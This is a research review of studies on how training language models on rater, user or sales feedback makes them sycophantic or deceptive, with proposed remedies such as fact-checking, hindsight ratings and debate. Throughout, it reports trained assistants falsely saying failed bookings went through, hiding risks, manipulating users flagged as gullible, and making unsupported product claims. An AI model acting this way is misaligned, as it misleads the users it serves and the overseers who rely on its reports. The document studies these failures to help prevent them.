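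The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. Because the bare corrections contained almost no information, this is weaker evidence that the model rewards falsehood than it first appears. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored it above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

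Five crowdworkers compared each sycophantic answer with an explained correction, for a total of 1,330 comparisons. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging responses to other people's misconceptions and were told not to look anything up.

The test deliberately favored the sycophantic answers. To produce them, the researchers prompted the model to deceive people as subtly as it could, then kept the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by another reward model. They describe no such selection for the truthful answers. The results therefore suggest how raters might fare against a skilled deceiver, not how often they would prefer an ordinary assistant's falsehoods. The researchers also acknowledge that a few of the supposed misconceptions may be true, which would make raters look worse than they were.

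A best-of-N experiment measured how often the reward model would pick a sycophantic answer over a truthful one. Sharma and colleagues again drew 4,096 answers per misconception from the model instructed to deceive, some of which refuted the misconception anyway. On the hardest misconceptions, an ideal selector that always picked a truthful answer if there was one still picked a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time. Claude 2's reward model did so about 75% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

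Even so, selecting answers with this reward model made them more truthful than the deceptive model's ordinary output. They were more truthful still when the researchers added an opening exchange before the conversation, in which the user asked for accuracy and the assistant agreed. The reward model could evidently detect some of the falsehoods that it otherwise rewarded.

With a more ordinary assistant, the effects on sycophancy were mixed. Using a reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 made the assistant less likely to accept a user's wrong answer to a question or to go along with a user who credited a poem to the wrong poet. The reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 used the same reward model, but during that training the assistant became more likely to go along with the wrong poet and to tailor its feedback to whether the user liked a piece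 of writing. The two settings had different starting models and prompts, so knowing that a reward model has a bias isn't enough to predict what an assistant will learn from it.

### A study of wrongly approved answers

The researchers in these experiments asked for the falsehoods. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF would make models more misleading when nobody had asked them to mislead.

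The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a competition problem. The models were Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, both small and long out of date.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other using a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of the problem's tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had relied on about that many simple tests. This reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as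 the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

People then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
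|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models became hardly any more accurate. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase. Evaluators also didn't try less hard when judging answers written after training. They used the full three minutes on the passages either way, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540).

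Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when it was wrong. Afterwards it argued consistently for the wrong answer, using invented statistics or carefully chosen quotations. The programming model, after training, wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions. Evaluators found this code hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

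In Lang's theory, approving a wrong answer is overestimation. The theory predicts that if approval rises but accuracy doesn't, people must be approving more wrong answers or rejecting fewer right ones. Wen and colleagues found that people approved more wrong answers.

In a control, they also rewarded the models for being correct. Accuracy improved, and wrongly approved answers increased much less. On the passages, evaluators often said they were unsure, because this training had not made the explanations convincing. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards, not RLHF in general, made the outputs misleading.

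### The failed replication

A second group of researchers, aiming to build on this work, inspected the published code and found that much of the passage was missing from training. Neither reward model received the passage when scoring an answer, so neither could check the answer against it. The question-answering model received only the first few hundred tokens. The second group had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it classified about 88% of the training questions as unanswerable from the shortened versions.

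A model in that position can rarely do better than guess, so arguing more convincingly is almost the only way it can earn a higher reward. The second group's own run of the original code fits this explanation. The reward rose while accuracy slipped, and the trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The group then fixed the set-up for one of the three cases, question answering with the Chatbot Arena type of reward. They gave the full passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, had the model reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, RLHF using a reward model trained on human preferences made the model substantially more truthful, raising its accuracy from about 50% to more than 70%.

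The full text probably explains most of the improvement, because accuracy stayed close to chance with the new model and instructions when the passages were still cut. But even with the cut passages, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline depended on the older model or its instructions as well as on the missing text.

The second group didn't rerun the other question-answering case. They found problems in the programming case too. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't test how much these problems affected the results.

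They also didn't repeat the human study, which limits what the replication can show, because a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing. Suppose the repaired model was wrong 28% of the time and people approved 70% of its wrong answers, as they did in the original study. They would be misled about 20% of the time. Before training, with half the answers wrong and 47% of those approved, the figure would be about 23%. People would be misled slightly less often overall, but they would find any particular wrong answer much harder to catch.

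### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design. They wanted to simulate supervision by people who can't check everything, such as annotators without time to read a long document to verify each answer. Earlier experiments had also kept the passage from the judges. They still described the result as unintended because they hadn't instructed, fine-tuned or rewarded the models to deceive human evaluators. They defended the shortened passages by pointing out that several popular training tools cut long inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They accepted that people could disagree about how to distinguish intended from unintended deception.

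The reply is convincing about the reward models. An annotator without the laptop's specification sheet is much like a reward model without the passage. The paper's appendix lists what the reward models received, and the passage isn't on the list, though the main text never mentions this. The second group objected that judges in the earlier experiments had help that these reward models lacked, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. Many annotators also lack such help.

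The paper is less convincing about the model that wrote the answers. A developer may be unable to give annotators the facts, but it would rarely train a model mostly on questions the model can't answer and require an answer every time. The experiment did this, which removed the main alternative to persuasive guessing, answering correctly. This criticism is a little weaker if the paper's control used the same shortened text. Rewarding correctness in the control improved accuracy on the passages, so the model could have learned something about which answers were right.

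The evidence supports a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests. People approved far more wrong answers after the training, and the replication gives no reason to doubt those measurements. The two question-answering cases show that RLHF can produce this result when the reward model can't check the answer and the model being trained usually can't find it. They leave open whether it also happens when the model could find the right answer, and the replication suggests that such a model may become more accurate instead.

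The programming case holds up somewhat better because most of the problem descriptions were complete. But the reward there came from two simple tests rather than a model of human preferences, so the case is evidence about what happens when a developer rewards work that passes a shallow check, which is similar to a hurried annotator's approval but not the same.

Models also face ordinary questions whose answers they can't know. Shoppers, for example, ask assistants about products for which the assistant has no data, and the honest reply is to admit that. Even having the facts may not fully prevent false claims. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that training for users' immediate satisfaction increased false claims about products both when the model lacked the relevant fact and when it had it.

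A repeat of the human study could separate the two causes. Researchers would give the answering model either the full passage or a shortened one, and independently vary whether the reward model sees the passage. The most informative combination would pair an answering model that can find the right answer with a reward model that can't check it, because this is probably the usual situation with a capable assistant and a busy annotator. Neither the original study nor the replication tested that combination.

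## What models learn from user approval and sales

When a company trains a model on user feedback, the users it tries to persuade are also its raters. Their feedback costs almost nothing to collect and tracks what the company wants, which is satisfied customers or sales.

User feedback is in some ways a weaker check on deception than annotators' comparisons. A user who gives a thumbs-up is rating a single answer, without a candid one to compare it with, and a customer can buy something without even having a good opinion of the seller.

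A model trained on user feedback also has more information about the person rating its answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally has no information about an annotator. But it can read a user's messages, and sometimes notes from earlier conversations, so it can learn which users reward which kind of answer.

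### Singling out the users who can be misled

Williams and colleagues tested this with simulated users. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, played the assistant, and in most settings the same model also played the users and gave the ratings. In each round, the researchers trained the assistant to write more like it did in the best-rated conversations and less like it did in the worst-rated ones. They then collected new conversations with the retrained assistant for the next round.

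In one setting, the assistant tried to book a flight or a restaurant table, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, it often said the booking had gone through. At other times it talked the user out of the trip, or kept asking for details as if there had been no error.

In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something risky, and the assistant learned to leave out the dangers. It told a transplant patient that skipping one dose of an anti-rejection drug probably wouldn't make much difference. In the remaining two, it learned to encourage violence and drug use in therapy-like conversations and to agree with political views no matter how extreme. The assistant had done almost none of this before training, apart from giving some bad advice about risky choices.

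The researchers designed the simulated users so that harmful answers could earn good ratings. For example, users who took the risky step always had a good experience with it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to find and exploit such a weakness within a few rounds of training, but not how many real users have it.

A further experiment suggests that the number of users who reward harmful answers may not matter much. In the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users reward such answers, and gave the assistant notes on each user's character. The assistant learned to mislead that 2% and behaved normally with everyone else. When a chef called Mateo confessed to shouting at his staff and his wife, the assistant offered to help him find the causes of his anger if the notes described him as independent. If they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff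 and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

An invented example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose 2% of a store's customers give a thumbs-up to 90% of misleading answers and 50% of honest ones. The other 98% give a thumbs-up to 30% of misleading answers and 60% of honest ones.

| Strategy | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Always honest | 59.8% |
| Always misleading | 31.2% |
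| Misleading only with the 2% | 60.6% |

Misleading every user would lower approval sharply, but misleading only the 2% of users raises it by 0.8 points. A company comparing the honest and targeted versions would need about 59,000 ratings of each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If it did detect the difference, it would count the targeted version as an improvement.

Real users are not labeled as gullible. In follow-up experiments where half of the users rewarded harmful answers, the assistant could also use subtler cues to tell users apart, such as small differences in their first messages, though it sometimes had more trouble doing so.

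Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original, and the model that targeted 2% of users was indistinguishable from it on them. Mixing in safety data, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, improved the therapy model's benchmark scores but did little to reduce its harmful answers. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to recognise as deception.

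### An update that users liked

The clearest case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in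 check.

A modest change in weights can be enough to make a flattering answer outscore a candid one. Suppose the main signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 below the candid one, and the user signal scores it 0.8 above. If the user signal has 20% of the weight and the main signal has 80%, the flattering answer ends up 0.24 behind (0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5). If the user signal has 40%, the flattering answer ends up 0.02 ahead. OpenAI has not published its weights.

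User approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. The users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then and decided to launch based on the users' response. A test that relies on user approval is unlikely to catch a fault caused by training on user approval.

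It is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed to the shift. OpenAI says only that the data likely amplified it, and describes no experiment that removed this signal and kept the other changes. OpenAI also didn't report whether the model made more false statements, so this is evidence about sycophancy rather than deception in general.

### What Claude's users rated highly

Mrinank Sharma, who led the 2023 study of sycophancy, also led *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations with Claude. It used an AI classifier to find exchanges that could disempower the user by distorting their beliefs about reality, making moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions that depend on their values.

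Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations the researchers examined. In some cases, Claude answered a user's story of persecution with "CONFIRMED". In others, it called someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. A few users later regretted sending them, including one who said "it wasn't me".

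The researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Differences in subject matter don't seem to explain this, because the pattern was consistent across subject areas.

Real users rated answers to their own questions, which makes the result more realistic than a simulation. But they saw no alternative answers, so they might have liked a more careful one just as much. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so a user could have been responding to another part of it. Only the first kind of harm involves false beliefs, and Claude may often have been mistaken rather than deceptive.

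The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. So a reward model can also favour disempowering answers even when its developer has tried to train it for honesty. The study doesn't show that Anthropic trained Claude on the thumbs-up ratings.

### Training for a satisfied shopper

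Liang and colleagues measured deception before and after training for immediate user satisfaction, in a simulated shop where they knew the facts about every product. They borrowed the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to truth, and looked for four kinds:

- Empty rhetoric sounds appealing but has no substance, such as praise for a car's "style, charm, and adventure".
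- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as in "studies suggest our product may help".
- Paltering uses true statements to mislead, for example by citing a fund's strong past returns and leaving out its high risks.
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

In the shop, a customer could see the prices of three products but had to ask the assistant about their features. The assistant had a list of features for each product. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no information listed about it. They recorded how often the assistant claimed that this product had the feature.

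| What the assistant's list showed | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

After training, a "yes" from the assistant was weak evidence that a product had the feature. The three situations were equally common, so a customer who ignored the assistant and assumed that the product had the feature would be right 33% of the time. When Llama 3 claimed that a product had the feature, its list confirmed this 73% of the time before training (87.5 out of 120.2) and 39% of the time afterwards.

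The models still seemed to have the facts. Liang and colleagues asked them separately whether each product had the feature and used the probability of a "yes" as a measure of belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the absolute correlation between a model's beliefs and its claims. The index is near 0 if the claims consistently match the beliefs or consistently contradict them, and near 1 if the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285, so the models' claims depended less on their beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that these probabilities are an imperfect measure of belief.

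All four kinds of bullshit became more common in the shop, with paltering up 57.8% and unverified claims up 55.6%. Paltering also did the most harm after training. It lowered the researchers' measure of how well customers' decisions turned out by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterwards. The reduction from an unverified claim hardly changed (0.58 before and 0.53 after). In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The original model named the two that had one. The trained model recommended a cheaper vacuum cleaner whose filter type wasn't listed, said that it "may meet your requirement" and praised its price and bagless design.

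The figures for paltering are less certain than those for false claims, because an AI judge had to identify paltering. The researchers gave 1,200 people definitions of the four kinds and asked them to look for one kind in a conversation from a different set of scenarios. The participants saw the conversation but not the facts behind it. Their agreement about paltering was only 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the majority 70% of the time.

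The increases were also much smaller outside the shop. Paltering rose by 7.9% on a broader set of scenarios involving 100 kinds of AI assistant, and by 4.1% on political questions.

*Machine Bullshit* doesn't specify whether people or simulated users gave the training ratings. The trained models came from the researchers' earlier work. More than 80% of the models' answers got a perfect satisfaction score, so whoever gave those scores rewarded answers that were often false.

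### Training on simulated purchases

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on simulated sales instead of ratings. Each model wrote two pitches for a real electronics product and was told to stay true to the product's description. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 shoppers who chose between the pitches. It based each shopper on a short biography, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou trained each model on the pitches that most shoppers chose, and in a second version also trained it to predict the shoppers' comments.

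The paper's best-known result is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests with the original model. Total sales couldn't rise, because shoppers always bought one of the two products.

| Model | Trained on | Win rate against the original | Pitches flagged as misrepresentation |
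|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chosen pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chosen pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen3 8B | Chosen pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen3 8B | Chosen pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

The 14% increase amounts to about three extra pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. An AI judge checked the pitches three times, and twice it flagged the same share before and after training.

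Misrepresentation still rose in all four cases in the table, which is some evidence of a real effect. It rose again in all four when the researchers defined the shoppers by age, sex, education, income and where they lived instead of by biographies. The largest increase in that test was from 2.44% to 3.58%. In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case didn't say what the case was made of, while a trained model called it "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description doesn't mention this.

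But deception can't explain most of the extra sales. Flagged pitches made up 2.6% of the total, so even if all of them had won, they would have added only 1.3 points to a win rate of 50%. In one case, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half with almost no gain in sales. The trained models must have learned mostly other ways to sell, along with some false claims.

El and Zou also tested one trained model's pitches on people. The 38 participants who passed attention checks compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained model's in 56.2% of 925 choices. This confirms that training made the pitches more appealing to people, but not that people preferred the deceptive ones, which were probably few.

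The same method produced larger changes when simulated users chose which of two social media posts to like. The share of posts with figures that didn't appear in the source article rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama. Competing for approval can evidently make a model less accurate, but it doesn't always do so.

The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 research on political persuasion, led by Kobi Hackenburg, found that training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. The researchers measured changes in participants' political opinions, so the result doesn't show whether people approve of inaccurate arguments.

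### A reward that did not clearly increase lying

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) offers contrary evidence. It introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which a customer-service agent has a business reason to deny customers something they are owed, such as a refund to their card. Nobody tells the agent to lie. The researchers first ask the model neutrally what the customer is owed, and they look for lies only where it answers correctly.

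They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on conversations that ended the way the company wanted. The model lied in 51% of cases before training and 52% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from an 8-point fall to a 9-point rise. Two other training methods with the same kind of reward changed the rate by about 0 and 2 points. Training on conversations where customers got what they were owed clearly reduced lying, to 40%. All the customers were simulated.

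### Why the results differ

| Study | Who gave the feedback | What earned the reward | Change in deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Good ratings | Large rise in all four settings |
| OpenAI | Real users | Thumbs-up, among other signals | More sycophancy; deception not reported |
| Sharma and colleagues (2026) | Real users | No training tested | Not applicable |
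| Liang and colleagues | Not specified | Immediate satisfaction | False claims about missing features: 11.8% → 67.9% (Llama 3) |
| El and Zou | Simulated shoppers | Winning the sale | Flagged pitches: 2.28% → 2.60% (Llama, with comments) |
| KnownLieBench | Simulated customers | The company's preferred outcome | Lies: 51% → 52% |

KnownLieBench conflicts with the increases that Williams, Liang and their colleagues found, but not really with the much smaller rise of 0.3 points in *Moloch's Bargain*, which an experiment with a margin of error of about 8 points couldn't detect.

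The most likely reason is that KnownLieBench's reward didn't depend on what the customer believed. The agent ended each case itself, for example by issuing a card refund or store credit, so it could earn the company's reward by issuing store credit whether or not it had convinced the customer of anything. In the booking and shopping experiments, the reward depended on the user's satisfaction, and creating a false impression was often the easiest way to satisfy the user.

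KnownLieBench's customers were also better at catching lies. They could look up the company's policy, and they detected 68% of the lies the model told before training. Liang's shoppers could see only prices, and the users in the booking experiment couldn't see the error message.

The training may also have been too weak to increase lying. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the model directly for lying, and its lying rate rose by only 5 or 8 percentage points, depending on the method. Neither increase was clearly different from zero. The outcome reward gave the model even less to learn from, since only 10% of its practice conversations ended the way the company wanted.

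The agent's instructions gave it a business reason to deny the refund, and it lied about half the time from the start. The instructions may therefore have already produced much of the deception that training would otherwise add. Liang and colleagues likewise found that telling untrained models to serve both a user and a company increased all four kinds of bullshit.

Models respond very differently to such instructions. In KnownLieBench, GPT-5.5 never lied without an instruction to do so, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases. The training experiments by Williams, Liang, El and their colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far less capable than either. These experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much training on approval or sales would make a model like GPT-5.5 deceive its users.

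## Ways of collecting judgements that favour honesty

Customers in the simulated shop rated misleading answers highly because they couldn't see the product features the assistant was describing. Developers can't give raters every fact, but they can change what raters look up, when they rate, who does the rating and what question they answer. Researchers have rarely tested how such a change affects a model trained on the ratings.

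Relying on confident raters would be a poor way to favour honesty. Jones and colleagues found that truth had its largest advantage with confident people, but people in their survey gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

### Checking the claims

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether giving people a way to check a chatbot's claims protects them from its false health advice. Their 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it a question from a prepared set, received false information and rated how credible it was. One answer claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

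The assistant's style was either highly conversational or plainer. Participants also got one of four versions of the page:

- no way to check the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button they had to click to check the answer before continuing
- a button they could click if they wanted to check.

People believed the false information more when the assistant was conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to people forgetting their usual doubts about machines, such as that they can't make subjective judgements. The warning icon didn't lower trust. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State's account of the study, McVerry (2026) reports that trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and that nearly half of those with a choice did so. People who checked were also less likely to accept the false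 claims as accurate.

Those who chose to check may have been more suspicious from the start. The compulsory button avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to it, but McVerry describes the effect of the two buttons together. A bigger limitation is that every answer was false, so the study can't show whether checking helps people tell true answers from false ones. The results would look the same if checking simply made people distrust whatever they read. Participants also never had to choose between two answers.

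Still, the result may explain why Anthropic's crowdworkers did so little fact-checking despite its instructions about honesty, since those instructions are more like the warning icon than the compulsory button.

Not every rater would have to check the claims. Suppose, for illustration, that raters who check choose the honest answer 90% of the time and the others choose it 45% of the time. The honest answer would then win most comparisons if more than one rater in nine checked (0.05 ÷ 0.45 = 11%). But if raters check only the claims that are easy to look up, a model could learn to deceive about the rest. Checking also does little against omissions, such as those in the silent laptop reply or in conspiracy arguments built from accurate claims.

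### Disclosing a sales motive

A store could instead tell shoppers that a manufacturer is paying for the recommendation. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and a "Sponsored" label made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The margin of error allows for a fall of up to about 12 percentage points, but even that would leave the chatbot with most of its influence. The chatbots sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

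More detailed disclosure made a chatbot less persuasive in a political experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Some saw no notice, some saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and others saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the full disclosure.

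The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. The "Sponsored" label did give people new information, but not about how the chatbot would slant its descriptions. The two experiments also covered different subjects, so the extra detail may not be the whole explanation.

Neither study compared disclosure with checking, so the evidence doesn't show that disclosure is always weaker. A short label is clearly a weak remedy, but full disclosure halved the chatbot's effect. The better argument for checking is that it can expose a false claim, such as a wrong battery figure, which disclosure leaves uncorrected.

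Showing raters the chatbot's instructions could also distort their ratings. People who saw the instructions rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, although it behaved the same way in every group. A reward model trained on such ratings might penalise a candid seller whose motive is disclosed as heavily as a deceptive one. Disclosure also depends on the company describing its instructions honestly.

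### Rating after the consequences

People can also rate an answer after they learn how their decision turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method based on this idea, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates them. A customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, the simulation shows whether the product meets the customer's needs, and the rater then judges the conversation.

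An immediate rating depends on what the rater expects to happen, and the assistant can influence that expectation. In a hindsight rating, the outcome comes from a simulation that can run without using what the assistant said. Even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, the assistant gains nothing by trying to influence it with false promises.

In their simulated shop, Liang and colleagues scored each decision as follows:

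- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

Suppose the silent reply leaves a shopper 95% sure that the cheap laptop suits long days away from a desk. The shopper expects a score of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. The candid reply leads the shopper to pay $1,250 for a suitable laptop when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,000, so it scores 0.8. The silent reply looks better on the day of the sale, but its true score is −1.

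The researchers trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on either immediate or hindsight ratings. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the score for the quality of customers' decisions fell below zero. With hindsight ratings, both improved. The pattern was similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses. The trained models in *Machine Bullshit* came from this project, so the satisfaction ratings that led them to make false claims were probably simulated too.

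Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 with 200 people. Each participant had to find a product with a required feature. They asked the assistant about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and all participants rated the assistant again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, which gave the researchers a measure of regret.

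| | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most important for preference data. People rated the two assistants almost identically before they knew the outcome, so a developer comparing them on immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to choose the better one. But one assistant had led many people to buy the wrong product, and its rating fell by more than a point once they found out.

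The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and the assistants' answers were written in advance, so the results could depend on a few unusually good or bad answers. The purchases were hypothetical. People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so they would not have blamed an assistant that wrongly talked them out of a good product.

Hindsight works best when the consequence is clear. A shop can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but a simulation of how a partner will respond to an apology would be a guess. A simulation can also reveal only the problems it includes, so a simulated week at a desk would not expose a laptop's poor battery. The method has not yet been shown to work when human raters supply the training data, because people in this study only judged the finished models.

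### Two advisers instead of one

A rater may also catch a misleading answer if someone has a reason to point out its flaws. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI model decides who is right. An opponent of the laptop reply that left out the battery would gain by mentioning it, so debate can expose omissions that a fact-check would miss.

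*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with human judges, who chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they couldn't read. In one version, a single AI adviser with access to the story argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In the other, two AI debaters defended opposite answers, and a tool marked which of their quotations came from the story. Judges chose correctly 60% of the time without help, 78% with the single adviser and 88% with the debaters.

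The researchers also used best-of-N sampling to make the advisers more persuasive and tested them on AI judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate, because the extra persuasion helped wrong answers more than right ones. Training also favours whatever persuades the judge, so training a single adviser that way could make its false answers harder to catch, while training debaters might make the truth easier to recognise.

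The quotations were essential to this design because, as Khan and colleagues warn, a debater could otherwise make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. Similarly, a shopper who hears different battery figures from two assistants cannot tell which is right unless one assistant can produce a specification sheet.

Later studies involved subjects on which people already had opinions, and debate helped less.

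| Study | Subject | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Unseen story | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science and technology | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of those views. GPT-4o, citing sources, argued either one side of a claim as a single adviser or both sides in a debate. When a single adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned that answer about half the time. Judges with mainstream views were 15 percentage points more accurate with debate than with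 a single adviser. For sceptical judges, the gain was under 5 points and could be due to chance.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants judged claims argued by Claude Opus 4.5 on subjects such as supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose by 16 percentage points with debate. The improvement was statistically significant, but it is less impressive than it looks because the judges started below 50% and would have gained almost 9 points by flipping coins. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, which is too few to be sure that even their final accuracy was better than guessing.

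Carro and colleagues raised accuracy to 65.3% by taking a vote, weighted by confidence, among several people who had read a debate. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Confidence also seems to be more informative after a debate than before one. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 94% of the time in the 2024 study and 74% of the time in the 2026 study.

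AI judges are a less reliable substitute. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

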